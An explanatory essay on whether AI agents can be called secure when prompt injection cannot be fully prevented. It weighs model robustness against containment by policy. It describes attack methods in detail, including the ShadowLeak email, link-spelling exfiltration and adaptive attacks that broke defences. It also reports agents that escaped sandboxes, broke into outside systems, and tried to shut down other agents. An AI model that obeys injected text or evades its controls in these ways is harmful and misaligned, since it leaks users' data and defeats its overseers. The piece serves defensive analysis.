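# Whether an AI agent can be called secure when prompt injection cannot be fully prevented

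## What prompt injection is and why nobody can promise to prevent it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's. With a simple chatbot, the usual result is a bad answer. An attack on an agent can do more harm, because an agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as a mailbox search, a web browser, a command line or a payment service.

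*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an agent runs. A user might ask it, in ordinary language, to summarize what recent emails mention about an event and save the summary to a file. The model requests an email search. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model then requests the next tool, and the loop continues until the task is done. Much of what the tools return is untrusted content, which means anything the agent reads that neither the user nor the developer wrote or vouched for. Anyone who knows an email address can put text in front of an agent that reads that mailbox.

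In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the application. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives a simple example. A developer instructs a model to translate whatever follows into French, a user tells it to ignore that instruction and output a taunt, and the model complies. An indirect prompt injection is placed in material that the agent reads while working, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. A job applicant could hide a line in a CV that instructs the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. Indirect injection is the main worry with agents because the user who is harmed has typed nothing wrong.

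### An email that ChatGPT obeyed

In June 2025, researchers at the security company Radware reported an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads for five to thirty minutes before writing a report. Users could connect it to their Gmail accounts. Radware's *ShadowLeak* is the researchers' account of the attack, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints much of the email used in it.

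The user made a harmless request, "I want you to do deep research on my emails from today", and asked the agent to check every source that might bear on a new employee's paperwork. The mailbox held a genuine message from human resources with the employee's name and address, and the attacker's message, titled "Restructuring Package – Action Items". Deep Research read both. It encoded the name and address from the genuine message, attached them to a web address supplied in the attacker's message, and opened it. The attacker controlled the server at that address, so opening the page delivered the data. The user did not click or see anything. The web request came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the user's network could not catch it.

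Most of the email reads like a follow-up from a slightly pushy colleague. It opens with a pleasantry about the week, refers to last Thursday's meeting and lists three action items. Two of them, about role descriptions and budgets, have nothing to do with the theft. The attacker presents the theft as a compliance check, describes the attack server as a lookup page for employee records, and claims the assistant already has full authorisation to use it. The text turns odd only further down, where it names a browser tool and repeatedly urges the assistant to try again if the page fails to load.

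The researchers found this style by trial and error. The agent refused when they simply told it to send personal data to an outside address, and again when they disguised the instruction as a request from the user. The attack became reliable once they added an instruction to encode the data first, which they presented as a security precaution.

OpenAI reports that the attack worked in half of its tests with that user prompt, while Radware reports a 100% success rate for its final variant. Neither account gives the number of runs, and the two may not have tested the same version of the email, so the gap is hard to interpret. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August 2025.

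In its post, OpenAI compares such emails to social engineering, the manipulation of people into handing over money or access. It concludes that filters meant to sort malicious inputs from ordinary ones usually miss a fully developed attack of this kind. Catching this one would require knowing whether the company really has a compliance system at that address, and whether the sender may authorise its use. That is much the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary facts.

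### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack that has been around for nearly thirty years. Programs use SQL to query databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into a query of the form "find the customer whose name is '...'". A visitor who types a closing quotation mark and then a second command can get that command executed, because the database receives one string and determines its structure from the punctuation.

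A parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, prevents SQL injection. The programmer sends the database a query with a blank in it. This fixes which parts are code before any visitor's text arrives. The text then fills the blank as a value. The database only compares that value with the stored names, so it treats a malicious command as a name that matches no customer.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, warns against expecting a fix for prompt injection equivalent to the one for SQL injection. Its author, David C, is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He points out that a database handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. An LLM only predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text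 of every email go into a single sequence, and each prediction can draw on all of it. Putting the developer's instructions first does not fix their role in the way that preparing a database query does.

Developers use special tokens to mark where the user's turn or a tool's output begins, and they train models to give tool output less authority. But the model processes these markers as input to the same prediction as the rest of the text, so they influence its output without constraining it.

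*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how weakly role markers can influence a model. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activations, which role the model was assigning to a piece of text. They trained them on identical passages wrapped in different role markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then labelled real user messages as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still gave a 76–88% probability that the messages were user text, and never more than a 20% probability that they were tool output. The models treated text that sounded like a user as user text, even when it was labelled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the attacks succeeded far more often where this confusion was greater. The four models are of moderate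 size (20 to 120 billion parameters), and larger ones may keep the roles apart better.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests comparing prompt injection instead to an older flaw that security engineers call the confused deputy. The name comes from a story that the programmer Norm Hardy published in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*. The deputy is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, on a commercial time-sharing system.

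The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to access that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and its user's, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given write.

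His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler uses only that capability when it writes debugging output. A user who has no capability for the billing file therefore can't make the compiler write debugging output there.

An agent reading a mailbox is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds the user's authority over the mailbox and the browser, and anyone who sends an email can suggest how to use that authority. Hardy's remedy worked because the compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model's decision to open a web page comes from one computation over the whole sequence, so a programmer cannot separate the user's wishes from the email's suggestions within it.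 David C therefore calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy".

He concludes that developers should try to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and should keep LLMs out of uses that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. His wording varies on how permanent the problem is. In one place he writes that the risk "can't be mitigated", and in another only that it is "very possible" that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated as SQL injection can be. His argument supports only the second version. Today's models have no boundary between instructions and data, but the claim that nobody will ever build a model with one is a prediction.

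### Unsolved, impossible and usually successful are different claims

People often confuse three claims about prompt injection: that nobody knows how to prevent it, that preventing it is impossible in principle, and that attacks usually work.

There is strong evidence that prompt injection cannot be fully prevented. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), called the problem unsolved at a trade conference in 2026. He reasoned that no reliable mechanism enforces different privileges within a single sequence of tokens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in claiming otherwise, has conceded that such attacks are unlikely ever to disappear completely, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*.

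How often prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on the attacker's effort. OpenAI writes that most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports a test of an email assistant in which the success rate rose from under 1% with fixed attacks to 96.7% with attacks refined against that assistant. A low average success rate is therefore no basis for promising to prevent attacks. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a check that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests. Attackers choose their own inputs, so they can keep looking for the other 1%.

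Impossibility is the hardest of the three to judge, because there are now actual theorems. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and that the same word gets the same vector whether it comes from the developer or from an attacker. Suppose an ideal observer has to guess from such an internal representation whether its source was trusted, with both equally likely beforehand. The smallest achievable error is

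$$P_e = \frac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same representations equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. Any overlap leaves some error. For single words the overlap is obvious. For the deeper layers of a model, where context has altered the vectors, the authors assume it.

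The second half of the proof concerns training, which covers only finitely many of the endless ways to reword or re-encode a message. Good behaviour on those versions does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. The paper concludes that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions about tools depend only on what a message means and not on how it is encoded.

This result is narrower than "prompt injection is impossible to prevent". The proof shows that finite training gives no guarantee, but not that every trained model has an input that breaks it. For example, a model that never called a tool would satisfy the requirement. The requirement also doesn't cover the Radware email, which worked because of its meaning. A model that obeyed every injected instruction, however worded, would meet it. Pant and colleagues also exempt designs that process trusted and untrusted text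 separately, and systems in which something outside the model decides which tools may run.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a different theorem, checked with the proof assistant Lean. It concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. No wrapper can do all three of the following: give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every result safe. The proof treats prompts as a connected space in which the safe ones have a harm score below some threshold. Because the wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave unchanged the prompts at the very edge of the safe region. Those score exactly at the threshold, so they do not count as safe. Proving that some clearly harmful prompts also get through requires a further assumption about how steeply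 the score rises. The paper notes that the theorem does not cover training, changes to the model's architecture, filters that reject a prompt outright, checks on outputs or human review. These include most of the defences that developers use.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, only conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. A conjecture seems to be about as much as the evidence supports. There are proofs that particular kinds of defence cannot be complete, and a record of broken defences, but no proof covers every possible design.

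### Why an agent cannot simply ignore what it reads

Forbidding an agent to act on any outside text would stop the Radware email, but it would also stop much of the work people want agents for. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent opens the page, finds that the issue depends on another one, and summarises both. Text on a web page has changed what the agent does in a way that helps the user. A tool's manual is also outside text, and an agent has to follow it to use the tool.

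Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The agent should act on that statement if it is true, but the same statement is an attack if it is false. They use this example to argue, informally by their own description, that no fixed policy can block every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can falsely make any claim that would justify an action if it were true, and an agent with no further evidence has to accept both the true and false versions or reject both. A human clerk with only the same mailbox would face the same choice, so a better boundary between instructions and data inside the model would not remove it. The argument no longer applies when the agent can check the claim against a source the sender cannot write to, such as the company's own record of approvals.

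## Two meanings of "secure": a model that cannot be fooled and a system that limits the harm

When people call an agent secure, they usually mean either that its model cannot be fooled by planted instructions or that the system limits the harm when the model is fooled. It matters which they mean, because nobody can promise that an agent will never act on a planted instruction.

An agent is *unfoolable* if its model takes only actions that the user's task warrants, whatever untrusted content it reads. An agent is *contained* if the effects of its actions stay within a policy, however its model behaves. A policy is a set of explicit rules about which actions and data movements are allowed.

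In symbols, let $A(M,u,x)$ be the actions that a model $M$ requests when it has a user's task $u$ and untrusted content $x$ in front of it, and let $W(u)$ be the actions that the task warrants in the circumstances. Let $E(M,u,x)$ be the effects that actually occur once the surrounding software has allowed or blocked those requests, and let $P$ be the effects that the policy allows. An agent built on a particular model $M$ is unfoolable if

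$$A(M,u,x) \subseteq W(u) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ and } x$$

and a system is contained if

$$E(M,u,x) \subseteq P \quad \text{for every } M, u \text{ and } x.$$

The containment condition must hold for every model $M$, including one the attacker wrote. A single bad input can prove that a model can be fooled, but it disproves containment only if a forbidden effect follows.

A model that could not be fooled would have read the Radware email without opening the attacker's address. In a contained system, the model could have been completely fooled and tried to open the address, but the surrounding software would have blocked it from sending mailbox contents to a server the user hadn't approved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts that outcome as a success, because a forbidden action that never takes effect does not violate the policy. But if the policy allows the agent to write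 reports, a fooled model can still fill one with the attacker's lies.

### What a task warrants

The definition of a model that cannot be fooled depends heavily on the word "warrants". Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant with messages such as one in which a contracts department mentions that an automated reply confirming receipt is fine. For the same email, the task warrants a reply if the user has asked the assistant to confirm receipt of contracts, but not if the user has asked only for a summary of pending legal mail.

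When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary Llama model replied to about 50% of such emails. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 85%. The researchers suggest that the training may have taught it to ignore text that looks like an attack, and these emails don't look like attacks. So a model can get better at ignoring crude injected commands without getting better at judging what its user wants.

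In their travel-refund example, an agent that can't tell a genuine approval from a forged one must pay the refund with the same probability $p$ in both cases. It therefore carries out the attack with probability $p$ and refuses the honest request with probability $1-p$. A strictly unfoolable model needs $p=0$, so it must refuse every honest request of this kind.

A narrower ideal, which is easier to define, is a model that never obeys untrusted content. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent with an otherwise identical one that has such a model, and counts only the leaks that the second agent would have avoided.

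### What containment takes for granted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as an operating system treats a program from an unknown source. The operating system lets the program run but gives it little access and checks its requests. The security argument should hold whether the model is well behaved, fooled or even secretly backdoored. More robust models are still welcome because they leave fewer attacks for the other defences to stop.

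The paper gives two reasons for not making the model the only line of defence. People's instructions are ambiguous, so permissions are unreliable if they depend only on how the model interprets them. Models are also fragile and may refuse a request but comply when it is reworded. The alternative is a reference monitor, ordinary code that checks every requested action against the policy before the action takes effect. It treats identical requests the same way, however persuasive the email that led the model to make them.

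Containment therefore requires no assumptions about the model, but it does require several about the rest of the system. The monitor, the policy, the operating system, the sandbox in which the agent runs, and any labels that record where data came from must all work correctly. Together, these parts are called the trusted base. Every route to a protected resource must pass through the monitor, and outside text must not be able to widen the agent's permissions. The trusted base must also withstand attacks by the agent, since a fooled model may probe it for flaws.

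These conditions are demanding, but engineers have long inspected and tested ordinary code, and they can sometimes prove properties of it. The argument also still holds if the model changes, whereas a developer has to measure the attack success rate again for each new model.

The conditions can fail even without an outside attacker, as they did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. During internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents found that a shared service for downloading software packages could make internet requests on their behalf. They used it to get around network restrictions and to pass messages between sandboxes that should have been isolated. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

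Some people conclude that a capable enough model will escape from anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the designers had blocked direct connections but overlooked an indirect one, so the monitoring was never complete. This diagnosis is fair but only partly answers the objection. The containment claim covers "every way the model might behave", including as a very skilled attacker, so a flaw that only such an attacker could find still breaks it. More capable models therefore make containment harder to achieve, even though its definition stays the same.

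Containment also doesn't help when the policy is wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the NCSC and four other agencies, describes an imaginary company that uses an agent to install software patches and lets it write to the whole file system. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Everything in the trusted base except the policy has worked as designed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to show that a policy captures what people want.

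### How far to rely on the model

OpenAI reaches a similar view by comparing an agent with a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers may lie about a refund never arriving, or make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some of the lies to work anyway, so it also has fixed software that limits how much the worker can refund and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person would have in the agent's position, and to build those.

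Comparing an agent to an employee is useful because companies hire people who can be deceived, but the comparison has two limits. The first is that an agent isn't accountable in the way an employee is. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in 2025 that users should eventually be able to trust the company's agent as they would their most security-aware colleague. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, replied in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that he would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it.

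The comparison also fails at scale, because a story that deceives one worker may not deceive the next, while every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Different models also seem to share many of them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried the best emails they had refined against Claude Sonnet 4.6, unchanged, on three models from OpenAI and Google, and the emails succeeded 63% to 93% of the time. Agents therefore need a limit on what all the copies can do together, as well as a limit on each one.

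David C of the NCSC says that an attacker who can steer a model could, at worst, do whatever direct access to the model's tools would allow. He recommends ordinary, non-LLM safeguards to reduce the possible damage. If the remaining risk is intolerable, he says the job may not suit an LLM.

Others think models are becoming so hard to fool that limits matter much less. Limits also take engineering effort, slow agents down and block some legitimate work. OpenAI itself expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, though it says using one won't always be feasible or affordable.

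The best evidence for this view is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an agent for programmers. Auto mode replaces most of its permission requests with automated checks that scan incoming text for injected instructions and block risky actions. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even without those checks, the average success rate was 0.09%. Willison (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee joked that the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is Willison's name for an agent that has private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

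But Trajectory Labs' attacks had been tuned on an older model, Opus 4.7, and a determined attacker would tune them on the current one. Alderson, in *AI safety vs security*, makes a similar point about a claim by Anthropic's Boris Cherny that the company has "largely solved" prompt injection in practice. Cherny's benchmark chart showed attackers succeeding 2% of the time against the best model when they had 15 attempts. By Alderson's rough estimate, an attacker would need 500 attempts to get through. For comparison, he notes that manufacturers redesigned hardware to prevent an attack on AES encryption, even though it required hundreds of millions of measurements.

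Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. As Willison describes it, Claude Code unpacked a downloaded archive and ran a harmless-looking program, which then loaded a malicious file from the archive. A commenter pointed out that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model had never obeyed an instruction from the attacker. It had still run the attacker's code, which no task called for. A model could score perfectly on injection tests and still be vulnerable to attacks like this.

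Auto mode's checks sit outside the main model, but they rely on models too, so they offer no guarantee against an attacker who can keep trying. The results are good evidence that most attacks now fail against the best models, but not that those models don't need limits. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

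### A refund agent with and without a cap

An invented example shows what a limit adds. A shop's agent reads customers' messages and issues refunds. Attackers send $n$ deceptive messages a day, a share $q$ of them succeed, and each success costs the shop $r$ dollars on average. The shop's expected daily loss is $nqr$.

Suppose the shop has tested its agent and found that 0.1% of attacks succeed. With 100 attacks a day and an average refund of $500, it expects to lose $50 a day, which it may accept. But attackers can send more messages and improve their wording, and the test doesn't limit the success rate, the number of attacks or the size of the refunds.

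Suppose the payment service caps total refunds at $2,000 a day across all customers and all copies of the agent.

| Attacks per day | Share that succeed | Expected daily loss with no cap | Largest possible daily loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | $50 | $2,000 |
| 100,000 (the attacker writes a script) | 0.1% | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| 100 (the attacker finds a wording that always works) | 100% | $50,000 | $2,000 |

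The right-hand column doesn't change, because the cap applies whatever the model has been told. It would apply even if the attacker typed the agent's refund requests by hand. If the shop takes three days to notice the fraud, it loses at most $6,000.

The cap limits the largest loss the shop can suffer, but a model that is hard to fool is still worth having because it reduces the expected loss. With the cap in place, the expected daily loss is at most $nqr$ or $2,000, whichever is smaller, so on a quiet day it is still at most $50.

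The cap can delay legitimate refunds, because they count towards it too. If the shop normally refunds $1,500 a day, some customers will have to wait after a busy weekend. An attacker who can use up the whole $2,000 every morning can make all of them wait, and the cap doesn't limit what the shop loses by angering them.

The cap also works only if the agent has no other way to pay out money. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support agent with a badly vetted scheduling component. An attacker who takes over that component can make the agent use old permissions that nobody has rechecked, then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A cap built into the first agent would not limit the others, which is a good reason to put it in the payment service they all share.

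### Why a leaked medical record is different

A cap suits refunds because the harm comes in small, interchangeable amounts. The shop can decide how much it can afford to lose, and it may get some of the money back. A cap suits medical records less well. Suppose a clinic's agent answers patients' emails and can look up their records. Even with a limit of one leaked record a day, the attacker chooses which record, and for that patient the loss is total. The patient bears this harm, although the clinic set the limit. The clinic can pay compensation afterwards, but an employer who has learned of a diagnosis will still know it.

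Limiting the amount of data doesn't help much either, because the damaging part of a record may be as small as a yes or no, such as whether someone has HIV. An attack on Claude's web-reading tool, which Willison described in July 2026, shows how little an attacker needs. Anthropic had restricted the tool to addresses that came from the user, from search results or from pages it had already opened, so that nobody could make it build a new address containing private data. Ayush Paul made a website with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by following the letters of their name. The sequence of pages Claude opened spelled out the name. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer through links that the rule allowed. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links it finds on the pages it fetches.

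For records, then, the policy has to prohibit any of their contents from reaching anyone the clinic hasn't approved. Another option is to remove the agent's access. David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from someone should have no more privileges than that person has. Under this rule, the clinic's agent could not open any patient's record while it was reading a stranger's email.

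Containment is therefore possible for medical records, but it has no margin for error. A single failure of the clinic's prohibition permanently exposes a patient's secret, whereas the shop only loses a little more money if its cap is a little too high. The remaining risk is that the trusted base has a flaw, or that whoever wrote the policy missed a channel, as Anthropic did with the links.

Whether the clinic may accept that risk depends on whose advice it takes. Under David C's rule, it could argue that the remaining risk is tolerable. The Directorate's stricter guidance recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule the clinic out. Willison wrote about a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an AI assistant, and all of them failed. He was impressed, but he still wouldn't recommend a system in which one injection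 could cause irreversible damage, since someone with a better method might succeed.

A defender of the clinic could reply that its receptionists get deceived too, and that the agent only has to do better than they do. This is a reasonable standard if the clinic can estimate both risks. It probably has some idea how often its staff send a record to the wrong person, but it knows much less about how the agent would fare against someone determined to get a particular record. An email that worked once could also work on every other clinic that uses the same agent.

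### Whether "secure" is the wrong word

People who hear that an agent is secure may well think nobody can trick it, and might then believe its summaries and stop checking its work. Press coverage can encourage this. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, but that the success rate was 3.7% with it off. David C tells buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

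Some also argue that "secure" sets a standard that defences against prompt injection don't meet. Willison (2025) points out that parameterised queries, used correctly, prevent SQL injection every time, and he thinks it is reasonable to want the same for prompt injection. Alderson agrees, calling a fix that works 99.99% of the time "a vulnerability with extra steps", though he accepts that no system as a whole is perfectly secure.

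This is a strong objection to calling a model secure because it resists most attacks. It is weaker against containment, since the refund cap meets Willison's standard by working every time, provided the payment service applies it correctly. The cap's guarantee is narrow, but so is that of a parameterised query, which won't stop a database from showing a customer someone else's order if the programmer set the permissions wrongly.

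The problem is mostly with using "secure" on its own. The shop can truthfully say that tricking its agent will never cost it more than $2,000 a day in refunds, but not that customers can rely on whatever the agent tells them. "Our agent is secure" sounds like a promise of both.

### What an honest claim has to name

An honest claim starts with the assets it covers. The refund cap protects the shop's money and does nothing for its customers' addresses.

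A security claim also has to describe the attacker, including what that person can write to and how many attempts they get. This is easy to get wrong. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which proposes a security architecture for healthcare agents, recounts a case in which an outsider persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for itself. The agent's memory linked to the document, which outsiders could edit online. Someone later added "holidays" on which the agent was to behave in particular ways, and the agent tried to shut down other agents and sent unauthorised emails. A security claim that assumed attackers could not reach the agent's memory would have been false.

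The forbidden outcomes need to be definite enough for software to check, such as refunds totaling more than $2,000 a day. A rule against "harmful refunds" is too vague. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the meaning of words like "harmful" and "sensitive" depends on context in ways that formal policy languages can't express.

The claim should include the assumptions because containment fails when one of them is false. If OpenAI's engineers had written down the assumption that the package service couldn't reach the wider internet, someone might have tested it. Finally, the claim should state the residual risk, which is the harm still possible when every defence works as intended.

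For the shop, the resulting claim might be that nobody who writes to the agent, however often they try, can make it pay out more than $2,000 a day in refunds, provided that the payment service enforces the cap correctly and the agent has no other way to move money. An attacker may still steal up to that amount each day, delay honest customers' refunds and make the agent give false answers.

Anthropic's post on auto mode meets this standard fairly well. It lists the outcomes that counted as a successful attack, such as data theft and financial fraud, and gives the software versions. It also discloses that the testers used their own browser connection and tuned the attacks on a different model. It acknowledges that some risk remains, but it can't set an upper limit on that risk, because a test of 720 attacks provides no fixed limit like the shop's $2,000.

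Even a complete claim establishes only that an agent is secure under a stated policy. To decide whether the agent is safe to trust for a particular use, someone must also judge whether the policy forbids the right things, whether the remaining harm is tolerable to the people who would suffer it, and how the agent compares with other ways of doing the job. The patching agent that deleted the firewall logs could be secure under its policy, but no sensible company would want it. An agent that summarises public news for one reader, with no private data and no tools except a search engine, might be reasonable to use even without a written policy, as long as the reader checks anything important before acting on it.

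## How well current models resist injected instructions

A refund cap limits how much a shop can lose, but its ordinary losses still depend on how often attacks succeed. That rate has fallen sharply. In one recent test, single attempts against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, succeeded 0.2% of the time. Such results depend on how hard the testers tried as well as on how well the model resists attacks, so they are easy to misread.

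### How developers raise and measure resistance

The main way to make a model resist injected instructions is to train it on attacks. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that writes prompt injections, and used its output to train GPT-5.6. This can work very well on the kinds of attack included in the training. For example, an early version of GPT-Red found attacks that disguise injected text as the target model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, according to The Hacker News (2026), and now succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6.

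Developers can also change how they present outside text to the model. Some use special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Others repeat the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task.

Classifiers, such as those in auto mode, add a check outside the main model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the part that scans incoming text, called probes, can also run without the rest of auto mode.

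Testers measure resistance by planting instructions in a realistic task and checking whether the agent carries them out. A static test replays attacks written earlier, often against a different model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps revising the injected text to get past the defence in place.

The attack success rate also depends on whether testers count successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success. In coding tests of Opus 5, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of all attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%).

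### Twelve defences that adaptive attacks broke

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, showed how misleading static tests had been. The researchers attacked twelve published defences, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

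For the automated attacks, the researchers used a program that repeatedly proposed attacks, scored how close each came to working and revised the best ones. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

Marking trusted text and repeating the user's request had held the attack success rate to as low as 1% in a static test, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Its success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, was 96%, up from 2% in the static test. Four classifiers did little better. The attack got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. One text that fooled a classifier looked like routine office policy and told the agent to log a rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. A classifier that blocked messages like that would also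 block a lot of genuine email.

A cleverer defence, MELON, runs the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, they probably came from an injection, because the user's request is no longer there to prompt them. The researchers' automated search for successful injections beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how it worked. When they let the search exploit MELON's published design, its success rate rose to 95%. It wrote an injection that told the model to ignore the malicious instructions if its task was to summarise.

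These tests favoured the attacker. The researchers used a lot of computing power and gave their automated search each classifier's confidence score, which a real attacker might never see. Two of the twelve defences were also meant for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. But security researchers normally assume a well-informed attacker, and human participants did better than the automated search with much less feedback. On a selection of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them.

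The results show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks was almost no evidence of resistance, but they don't rule out improvement. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed, while generating new attacks during training protected models against the kinds of attack it covered. GPT-Red seems to be a step toward the second approach.

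### A public competition against thirteen models

The defences in that study were mostly additions to existing models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the leading models resist attacks by themselves. It reports on a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and with government institutes in the UK and US. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

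To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing message in the mailbox contains the attacker's text. If the attack works, the assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary.

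Attack success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate against every model, so the attackers had not run out of ideas when the competition ended.

The researchers then tried a selection of successful attacks on the other models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model, whereas none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. A company that switches models therefore can't assume that old attacks will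 stop working.

Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound on what a single message can do, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. That bound seems too low, because an attack that caused the harm but left a trace in the reply counted as a failure, and many attempts came from people who were still learning. A skilled attacker who didn't care about being noticed might well succeed more often than the average participant.

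### What changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its results on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. An attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Rates for competing models reached 92%. Eight months later, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%.

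The 4.7% and 0.2% figures aren't directly comparable because the two Claude models took different tests. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which covers tool use. It tested Opus 5 on a newer benchmark, whose 28 scenarios also include coding and operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic took the newer benchmark's 1,130 attacks from an earlier competition, choosing ones that had worked on several models. The test was static, meaning that nobody revised the attacks against Opus 5.

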